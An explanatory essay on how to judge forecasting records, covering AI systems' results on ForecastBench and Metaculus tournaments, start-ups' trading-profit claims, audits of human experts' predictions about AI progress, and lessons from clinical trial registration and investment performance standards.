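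In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for a difference was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A high p-value means only that the data can't separate two forecasters, so "likely parity" is a fair description, but the results don't prove equality. The institute warns that its comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

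Critics argue that the top systems may owe much of their success to market prices. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the answer, points out in *Not So Fast* that the institute's earlier analysis found a correlation of 0.994 when it tested whether GPT-4.5 was copying market prices. It adds that some "market questions", such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, depend more on sports statistics than on judgment about unprecedented events.

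In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) checked how many of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters beat the market price they were shown. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price. None did clearly better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. Cassi's system may therefore be as good as the superforecasters on these questions, but neither has been shown to predict better than the market.

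Copying the crowd earned even better scores under ForecastBench's original rules, which scored unresolved market questions against the crowd's forecast from the day before. If the crowd moved from 30% to 32%, a system that had copied the 30% had a squared error of only 0.0004.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments compare AI systems, or bots, with Pros, people Metaculus has selected for their track records. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament of 173 bots and 297 scored questions that began in January 2026. Ten Pros answered 99 of the questions, which Metaculus drew at random from the bots' list with some limits on scheduling. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had only the last 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

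Metaculus scores the forecasts standing when a question closes. It combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and compares the results with a head-to-head score. On a yes-or-no question, this is

100 × ln(bot team's probability for the actual outcome ÷ Pro team's probability for it)

A score of 0 means the bots and the Pros tied. If the Pros gave 70% to something that happened, a score of −20 would mean the bots gave it about 57%. The table uses the spring analysis and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

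| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (implied by p = 0.935) |

The bots have clearly improved since 2025. The summer result is compatible with a tie or with a gap of several points in either direction, and the change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

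The bot team consists of the top ten of 274 bots in the summer. Choosing them on the questions used for the comparison would have greatly overstated their skill. In the spring, a single bot's average over 99 questions was uncertain by almost 4 points. If all 173 bots had been equally good, the luckiest ten would have looked about 7 points better than they were, far more than the final gap.

In its spring analysis, Metaculus avoids this by ranking the bots on questions that the Pros don't answer. The same method would give the same protection in summer. Some hindsight remains because the two sets of questions ran over the same months, so Metaculus could identify the best bots only after the season, while it chose the Pros beforehand. Luck can also carry over if both sets include questions about the same election or war. Using the previous season's top ten bots would be a stricter test, though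 many of them may have changed by then.

The result also applies only to the strongest bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer. Excluding weak bots matters more than choosing exactly ten, since teams of two to ten all scored around −2 in the spring. The best single bot scored −4.51.

Rankings of individuals are more vulnerable to luck. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer. Metaculus cautions that comparing more individuals makes it more likely that someone will be misranked by chance.

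### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest of about fifty questions that people and AI systems can enter. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places, and the news agency AFP reported that no AI had won before. In the spring, humans had come first and second and a system from the company Preseen third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander. The summer contest looked close for most of its run. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by de Neufville, who works with Preseen, shows bots in first, fourth and fifth place on 20 August.

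Fifty questions are too few to identify the best forecaster, and people hear about the systems that win. To interpret the result, readers need to know how many AI systems entered and where the others finished. Bots took five of the top ten places in August, which is better evidence of skill than a single win because one system's luck could not explain it.

Ranks among all entrants can also mislead, because the total score rewards answering many questions. A bot can easily answer them all, while many people answer only a few. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 23rd of 539 in the autumn 2025 Cup. It was also 23rd among the 42 entrants who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, just below the middle.

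The contests cover only a narrow kind of question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks AI systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts as an open problem. One such forecast would estimate how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Trading profits

Some start-ups point to their profits instead. Founders told Alexander in July 2026 about turning $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi and about beating the stock market by 25%. A forecaster can get a good Brier score by copying the market price, but can't make a profit that way. Real profits also can't come from leakage, since nobody can trade on questions that have already been resolved.

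A profit is stronger evidence of skill when it is larger and came from fewer attempts. The reported Kalshi profit is hard to attribute to luck if the account really began with $35 and received no other deposits. At fair prices, a trader without special insight can't raise the account's expected value, so the chance of multiplying it by 57,000 is at most 1 in 57,000. If a company opened 1,000 such accounts, the chance that at least one did this well would be at most 2%.

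If the owner later deposited $50,000, the chance of reaching $2 million by luck could rise to as much as 1 in 40. With so many customers trading, it is also more likely that at least one account would grow this much by luck, and a journalist is more likely to meet the founder whose account grew than the thousands whose accounts shrank. Even a real edge may come from reacting to news faster than other traders, a skill that is little evidence of how accurate forecasts for next year will be.

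The stock market claim is easier to explain by luck. If a strategy has no edge and its yearly return relative to the market has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, it has an 11% chance of beating the market by at least 25 points in a year. If a company runs ten independent versions, there is a 67% chance that at least one does, and the company may retire the other nine for what seem like good reasons.

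A reader would therefore need to know:

- how many accounts the company and its founders have opened, including closed ones, with all deposits, withdrawals and fees
- which versions traded with real money and which only on paper, when each started and stopped, and how each did
- who chose the starting date of the reported period, and whether they chose it after seeing the results
- how many separate events the bets depended on, since fifty bets on one election may amount to one.

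Start-ups have a legitimate reason to keep their trades secret, because rivals could copy a profitable strategy. An accountant could confirm the full list of accounts and their totals without publishing any trades. Until someone does, reported profits justify taking a system seriously but are a poor basis for estimating its accuracy.

### What to record about an AI forecast

A person's forecasting record is tied to that person. A model name such as "GPT-5.1" doesn't identify a forecaster nearly as well, because the same model can give very different results in different settings.

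| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model, exact version and settings | With the same prompt and news source, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points against Metaculus's other in-house bots on its high reasoning setting and 4.6 on the standard one |
| Prompt and surrounding software | In FutureSim, Qwen3.6 Plus improved over the simulation in the developers' software but became less well calibrated in its recommended software |
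| Search tools, with a copy of what they returned | Web pages change, and a system that saw the market price may have copied it |
| Date and time of the forecast | A later run may have seen more news |
| Number of runs and how the developer combined them | Metaculus's in-house bots forecast each question five times and submit a combined number |

The prompt includes any instructions the provider adds. Paleka and colleagues cite reports that the hidden instructions for Anthropic's Claude app mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's training data stopped in November 2024. Most providers keep a numbered version of a model unchanged, but they can edit the added instructions at any time.

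The number of runs matters because language models don't always give the same answer twice. In Hindcast, the best model's average Brier score varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of about 0.008. The best of 20 such runs would typically score about 0.015 better than the average by chance alone. Developers should report the average of all runs, or say in advance which one counts. They should also log questions the system failed to answer. Some of Metaculus's bots missed questions because of outages or badly formatted replies, and without a log nobody can tell these innocent failures from deleted forecasts.

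FutureEval lets outside developers change their bots during a season, so a final score can cover several systems under one name. Metaculus keeps its own bots fixed, and at least some ForecastBench entries, such as Cassi-2026-05-10, carry a date. If every change started a new record, a developer who updates monthly would never accumulate enough questions to show skill. A developer can publish both a record for the current version and a combined record for all versions. The first is evidence about the system a customer would be using, while the second shows how well the team keeps its systems accurate as models change.

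## Judging human experts' forecasts of AI progress

A developer can log every forecast an AI system makes, but nobody keeps a complete list of human experts' predictions about AI progress. Experts mostly make these predictions in interviews, essays and posts, often without a probability or a deadline, so someone has to turn their remarks into a record before anyone can judge the experts. Experts can grade their own predictions, other people can collect and grade them, or researchers can ask many people the same questions at the same time.

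### Authors who grade themselves

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They give each numerical result as a pace, where 100% means that reality kept up with the scenario and 50% means it moved half as fast. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

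In the scenario, a leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value by October, after about six months, roughly a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, to about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions are about computing power, where progress was mostly on pace. Averaging all 15 equally gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The AI Futures Project prefers to average within each category first, which gives 58% to 66%, because it thinks computing power is less informative than measures of what AI can do. If the seven computing predictions averaged 100%, for example, the other eight would have to average 53% for the overall mean to be 75%. If those eight formed four equal categories, the average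 of the five categories would be 62.5%. Both methods are defensible, and the AI Futures Project publishes both results with a spreadsheet of every prediction.

The choice of baseline also affects the score. AI 2027 included a graph forecasting AI's coding "time horizon", which the research organization METR measures as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given success rate. The published graph contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as that graph predicted, but 104% as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' April 2025 model. An auditor should use the published graph for the main result, because readers saw that forecast, and report the corrected comparison next to it.

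For predictions made in words, Lifland and Kokotajlo quote the original passage and comment on it. They admit some errors, such as expecting the leading company's rivals to be three to nine months behind when the gap was nearer zero to two months. They also say that one long passage about training was already true when they published it. Easy hits like this make a scenario look better than it is. To account for this, an outside grader in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* rated Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from 2021, for boldness as well as correctness. The top boldness score, 5, was for prescient claims with no existing trend to go on. The grading took about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and was not fully independent, because it changed slightly after the grader showed it to Lifland.

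An italic update below the page's original 65%, dated July 2026, now gives a preliminary new figure of about 75%. Leaving the old number in place is good practice, but the text below the update still uses 65% to estimate when superintelligence might arrive, so readers have to notice that those dates are older than the update. The new 75% matches the simple average from February, although the two come from different data.

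The annual State of AI Report also grades its own predictions and publishes the complete list. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing and 57% if they count as half. For the latest ten predictions, which include two hits and five partial hits, the corresponding rates are 20% and 45%. According to the report, its authors never edit a prediction after publishing it. They also keep late successes as misses, such as a 2018 prediction about computer chips and the US–China trade war that came true years after its deadline.

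The predictions have no probabilities, so a hit rate of 48% can't show whether the forecasters were well calibrated. They say they deliberately predict unusual events. A 48% hit rate would be impressive if they thought each event had a 30% chance, but poor if they thought each had an 80% chance.

### Collecting the loudest claims

Outside collectors have less reason to grade generously, but they choose which claims to grade. AI Forecast Ledger, which published *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), says it logs "the loudest public predictions about AI". On 15 August 2026 it listed 12 predictions, five of which had settled. Only one of the five had come true, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join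 the workforce as agents that year.

Claims usually attract attention because they are extreme, and extreme claims come true less often. Suppose experts make 900 ordinary predictions, of which 70% come true, and 100 bold ones, of which 20% do. Their overall success rate is 65%, but someone who collects only the bold predictions will report 20%. Five claims are also too few to measure accuracy reliably. If each had an even chance of being right, at most one would come true 19% of the time.

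The list also treats optimists and sceptics unevenly. All four misses are predictions that something big would happen soon, so they could be scored once their deadlines passed. The main sceptical claim, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that human-level AI is about a decade away. It will stay pending until human-level AI arrives much sooner than that or the decade ends. A fair compiler would also look for sceptics' short-term predictions, such as that the next year's models would disappoint.

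The ledger documents its grading well. Each claim has a written grading rule, links to archived evidence and a dated history of changes, and two AI models check the verdict independently. But its rules sometimes test a different claim from the one the expert made. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that within five years, AI would "do better than radiologists" and that people should stop training them. The ledger's rule tests whether demand for radiologists fell, and the prediction counts as a miss because their number in the US rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That is strong evidence against the advice to stop training them, but AI could have become better at reading scans while hospitals kept hiring.

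The ledger's one hit has a similar problem. It is credited to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had bet on the event against the researcher Paul Christiano. People can sensibly bet on an event they think is unlikely if the odds are good enough, so readers can't tell from the hit what probability Yudkowsky gave.

By 4 September, AI Forecast Ledger had removed a pending claim that AI agents would earn revenue, and its headline had changed from "5 of 12 forecasts settled" to "5 of 11". Removing one pending claim doesn't affect the success rate yet, but a collector who dropped claims as they started to look right or wrong could produce almost any rate. Readers can see the change by comparing the two issues.

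### Who writes 90% of the code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it. The AI Forecast Ledger marks the first claim as missed. In October 2025 Amodei said that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams, but "not uniformly".

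Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* looks at several readings, using Amodei's statements and conversations with Anthropic employees.

| What "the code" might mean | Share written by AI, October 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All professional software | Much lower than at Anthropic | Clear miss |
| Code that Anthropic added to its shared codebases | About 50% | Miss |
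| The same, for a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | Hit |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Unclear |

Redwood Research concludes that Amodei's six-month prediction was probably false in the ordinary sense, even if it applied only to Anthropic. It estimates that a fair version would come true after 9 to 15 months. Daring Fireball had saved the prediction expecting to laugh at it a year later, but in *Claim Chowder* (March 2026) it decided that Amodei's main mistake was oversimplifying. The two judgments are compatible because the first concerns the six-month deadline and the second concerns the general direction.

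Amodei also gave no probability, which matters as much as the missing definition. Redwood Research suggests that his words imply about a 65% chance within six months, which would give the failed forecast a Brier score of 0.42. If "I think we will be there" meant 90%, the score would be 0.81. His second sentence is even harder to score, because saying that something "may" happen isn't wrong if it doesn't happen.

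Amodei could have made his prediction precise by adding one sentence: "By 11 September 2025, AI will have written at least 90% of the lines that Anthropic adds to its shared codebases, with 70% confidence." Public figures have little reason to be so exact. *Tracking expert influential predictions about AI* argues that the lack of tracking rewards vague predictions and punishes people who risk making specific ones. Redwood Research worries that its criticism could discourage company leaders from making specific predictions, and promises to praise them when they do.

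### Asking everyone the same questions

If researchers write the questions, experts can't choose easy ones or reinterpret them later. In an early version of this approach, the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 AI questions from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), 69 had clear answers by June 2023.

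In May 2023, Metaculus (2023) published a review of all its AI questions, partly to answer a critic who had called its forecasts "near chance". The critic had calculated a Brier score of 0.237 for the crowd from a small subset of questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, the crowd scored 0.207, and a version of the crowd forecast that gave more weight to forecasters with better records scored 0.182.

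Metaculus compared these scores with 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, which is easy to beat. If 30% of the questions had resolved Yes, always saying 30% would have scored 0.21, about the same as the crowd's score. The 88 questions with numerical answers are better evidence. The crowd's average error on them was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers.

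Users chose which questions to answer, and the questions covered funding, laws and company strategy as well as what AI can do, so the overall scores don't show how well anyone predicts AI's abilities. Metaculus was also grading itself. Readers had to request the data, and the code was too messy to publish.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more controlled comparison in 2022. It asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that resolved first. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

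| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Language models improved at all four tasks for much the same reasons, so the four results are not independent. The evidence in favour of the experts is therefore closer to the ratio between the columns for a single question, which is between two and four. If the results were independent, you could multiply the four ratios, and the experts' forecasts would have made the results about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did.

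Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple program that assumed no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, so they didn't simply underestimate technology in general. The experts' median forecast was that 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would be captured from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

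The institute had hoped to learn whose warnings about human extinction to trust, but people's accuracy on the short-term questions barely correlated with their views about long-term risks. A good record of forecasting AI benchmarks is therefore weak support for an expert's views about risks by the end of the century.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys its members monthly. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it aims to map the full range of views among experts and the public, not just the most prominent ones. The panel has more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The superforecasters qualified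 through the intelligence community's tournament or through Good Judgment.

A badly worded question can make a panel's forecasts hard to interpret. LEAP's members had to estimate what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. *A major flaw* (2025) points out that the institute reported these estimates as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a member could answer 23% either because they see a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and otherwise expect no one to, or because they are certain that progress will be mixed and 23% of the panel will choose it. The institute later corrected the wording in its paper.

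Asking many people the same question can also expose overconfidence before the answer is known. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answer. Readers could answer with a range as wide as 0 to 100, but on a question about how AI would rank in programming contests by 2027, their ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could turn out to be right.

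### Did almost everyone expect too little?

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own from LEAP. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, while experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted would take six months typically took six to 18.

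| Measure | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard maths test, end of 2026 | Below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, end of 2026 | Below Todd's | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
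| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | Not stated | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion (for "frontier" AI) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave it a 5% chance of happening that year. AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, although Todd notes that formally validating the result could take several years.

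Todd wrote in October, before most of these questions were due. A December forecast that is too low can be proved wrong in April, but one that is too high can be proved wrong only at the deadline, so grading early makes forecasters look too cautious. This matters for Todd's revenue forecast, which he says might prove too high. Early grading can't explain the maths and coding results, which far exceeded the forecasts months before the deadline.

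Todd also chose the measures after seeing the results, and he had argued in 2025 that very powerful AI could arrive by 2030. But he includes his own mistakes and notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. His conclusion is best supported for benchmarks, mathematics and revenue.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from a survey with the results at the end of the year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasts were too low for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), and for Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual). They were too high for the coding test SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 81% actual).

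The forecasters covered in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* were probably more bullish than most, with a median date of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. They answered just after a new OpenAI model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, which gave them a lot of information about the year ahead. Even so, they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. The evidence suggests that most people underestimated AI progress in 2025 and 2026, but forecasters who were paying close attention to recent trends did much better in 2025.

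A forecaster who misses in the same direction on many questions may have made only one mistake. Todd says he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he put many of his forecasts halfway between the fast and slow trends. One wrong guess about the trend was enough to make several of them too low. Some experts Alexander spoke to doubt that AI is unusually hard to forecast.

### Auditing one expert

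A reader can judge one person's forecasts with the same rigor the panels use, even though that person never answered a fixed list of questions.

1. Choose the period, the subjects and the kinds of source before reading anything, for example every interview, essay and post about AI in 2025 and 2026. If there are too many claims to grade, draw a random sample. A commenter on *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* asks for the same thing, either a database of exact wordings or a large random sample.
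2. Copy each claim in the speaker's own words, with its date and context. Headlines often drop the word "may". Repeating a claim in ten interviews makes one forecast, unless the date or the probability changes.
3. Write the grading rule before looking up the outcome, and say what would change the verdict. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay predicting human-level AI by 2027, does this for every verdict. If a claim has several reasonable readings, grade each one, as Redwood Research did.
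4. Translate words into probabilities with one table for everyone. If "I think X will happen" counts as 75% for an optimist, "I think X won't happen" must count as 25% for a sceptic.
5. Treat each new statement as replacing the last, and score all of them over a fixed period.
6. Compare the result with what others said about the same question at the same time, such as a LEAP median. List open and ungradable claims separately, and give bounds if some claims are known to be missing.

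Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, is a good test of the fifth step because he has changed his dates several times and published each change. In the scenario, AI automates coding in March 2027. By the start of 2026, he had moved his median forecast for this milestone to late 2029. In April he moved it to mid-2028, citing faster progress on coding tasks (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The update defines the milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software.

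The table shows how many months off each forecast date would be for three possible arrival dates. Here "late 2029" means November 2029 and "mid-2028" means July 2028. The last column averages the two medians, each of which was in effect for three months in the first half of 2026.

| If AI automates coding in | Scenario: March 2027 | January–March median: late 2029 | April–June median: mid-2028 | Average for the half-year |
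|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | 4 | 28 | 12 | 20 |
| July 2028 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| November 2029 | 32 | 0 | 16 | 8 |

Whatever happens, an admirer can quote a date that was at most four months off, and a critic can quote one that was at least 16 months off. Scoring the forecaster by the average distance from the outcome prevents both from choosing the date that suits them. This score works for medians because forecasters minimize it in expectation by giving their true median.

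Todd describes the scenario as the authors' most likely single path, which can come earlier than their median date, so it has its own column. An auditor should grade the scenario using the pace measure and use the medians to judge what Kokotajlo believed.

The auditor also has to check that a revised date refers to the same event. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become slightly earlier. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", meaning a company's AI replacing its human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. It is a later milestone than automated coding, so putting the November date in the same row as April's would misrepresent the change. The forecast also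 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so the auditor should mark it as void if governments or companies do.

Uncertain measurements can also make a clear forecast hard to grade. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with an 80% chance of more than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March METR's estimate for a new model was already about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. But the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the range she had forecast. Unless an auditor decides in advance to use METR's central estimate, the same result could count for or against her.

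The same procedure applies to sceptics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a forecast about AI and mathematics that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Todd lists Schmidt as one of the few people who saw the progress coming. If the auditor's table converts "pure fantasy" to a probability of 2%, and the event has happened by its deadline, Marcus gets a Brier score of 0.96. Before recording that score, the auditor should check whether Marcus was rejecting the whole forecast or only its date, just as the auditor should check whose code Amodei meant.

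Dated records also show when a forecaster keeps moving the predicted date. Someone who said in 2024 that human-level AI was ten years away, and says the same in 2026, has moved the date from 2034 to 2036. An optimist who always says "two years" is also moving the date. Either may have good reasons for the change, but each statement still gets its own date and score.

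## Rules for keeping a trustworthy record

Drug companies and investment firms can also make many attempts and show only the best. Both fields have formal rules against this, and researchers have measured how well the rules for drug trials work.

### Registering clinical trials

A clinical trial compares patients who get a treatment with similar patients who don't. Researchers were once largely free to measure many outcomes, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure, and present whichever one improved as the main result. They could also leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

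A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database in which researchers describe a trial's design and name its primary outcome, the main measure by which they will judge the treatment. In 2005, an international committee of medical journal editors gave researchers a strong incentive to register their trials. Its member journals would publish a new trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling any patients.

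US law also requires researchers to post results within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. According to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), this applies to good and bad results, whether or not the product reaches the market. The requirement covers most trials of products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, but not the earliest safety trials.

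Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large, publicly funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 published later were registered before publication, and only two (8%) showed such a benefit.

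Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the investigators could have chosen their main outcome after seeing the results, about half of these trials might have looked successful. Some of the 12 benefits may be real, but luck would produce several. At the usual threshold, a useless treatment has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit on any one outcome and a 26% chance of showing at least one across 12 independent outcomes.

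Kaplan and Irvin warn that their study can't show that registration caused the drop. The share of trials that used a placebo barely changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after), so tougher comparisons don't explain it. But ordinary heart care improved over the same period, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add a benefit. Twelve of the 25 later trials also received their first funding before the 1997 law, so their investigators almost certainly registered them after they had begun.

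Broader comparisons show a smaller effect or none. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) compared trials of the same treatments. Trials registered late or not at all tended to show larger benefits, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. *Association Between Trial Registration and Positive Study Findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) found little evidence that registered and unregistered trials differ in how often they report positive findings. Both studies covered only published trials, so they could not measure the benefit of making unpublished ones visible. Registration probably reduces exaggeration, but the fall from 57% to 8% is a poor estimate of how much.

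Late registration weakens the protection that registration provides. Dechartres and colleagues found 225 registered trials. Researchers had registered only 74 of them on time, and they had registered 54 after they finished collecting the main data, which is like timestamping a forecast after the outcome is known. The problem has continued. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* reports late registration for a fifth of the registered trials in its 2017–2021 sample.

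### Outcomes that changed anyway

Registration helps only if somebody compares the published results with the original plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. One researcher listed the outcomes named before each trial began and looked for them in the published article. A second researcher checked the list, and a senior academic repeated the work.

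Goldacre and colleagues found discrepancies between planned and reported outcomes in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 outcomes that were not in the original plan, without labeling them as new. Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article disclosed the change, because researchers often have good reasons for changing their plans.

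The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The New England Journal of Medicine and the Journal of the American Medical Association rejected every letter, although all five journals had endorsed the reporting guidelines that the articles broke. Registration had not prevented the switching, but the team needed the original plans to count it.

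Enforcement of the US law on posting results has also been weak. The FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the database, and it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The FDA can impose fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026), but Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* says the agency rejected a petition to start fining offenders.

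The FDA's commissioner accused companies of suppressing bad results. The lawyers Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, think most gaps in reporting come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. They count only eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021. Readers of a forecasting record often won't be able to tell concealment from disorganization either, so a good rule has to guard against both.

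### Keeping closed accounts in the average

Investment firms manage money for many clients and could advertise only the accounts that did well. The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), a voluntary code run by the CFA Institute, a professional association, address this by requiring firms that adopt the code to group their accounts.

CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) for Firms* (2019) requires a firm to put every fee-paying client account whose investments it controls into at least one "composite", a group of accounts with a similar strategy. The firm then reports the group's average return, weighted by account size. When a client leaves, the account's past returns stay in the average.

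Suppose ten accounts of equal size follow the same strategy. Over a year, seven gain 10% and three lose 20%, and the clients who lost money then leave. The composite's return for that year is 1%, but it would be 10% if the firm could drop the closed accounts.

Other requirements block subtler forms of selection:

- Firms can't change the definition of a composite retroactively, or move an account to another composite because they have changed tactics.
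- A discontinued composite must stay on the firm's list for at least five years.
- Firms can't join real returns to theoretical ones, such as those from a backtest.
- They can't choose which prospective clients see the report. If they find a material error, they must send a corrected version to current clients who received the wrong one and try to reach prospective clients who did.
- The whole firm must comply. It can't claim to meet the standards "except for" some part.

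The standards recommend, but don't require, that an independent verifier test whether the firm's policies for grouping accounts and calculating returns meet the standards and whether the firm follows them. A firm can therefore claim compliance without any outside check.

Firms also don't have to include every fund in a composite. They can leave out funds that pay no fees, which may include incubated funds. If a firm doesn't offer a pooled fund's strategy to individual clients, the 2020 edition of the standards no longer requires it to create a composite just for that kind of fund, according to CFA Institute's *Ten Takeaways from the GIPS Standards Conference* (2020).

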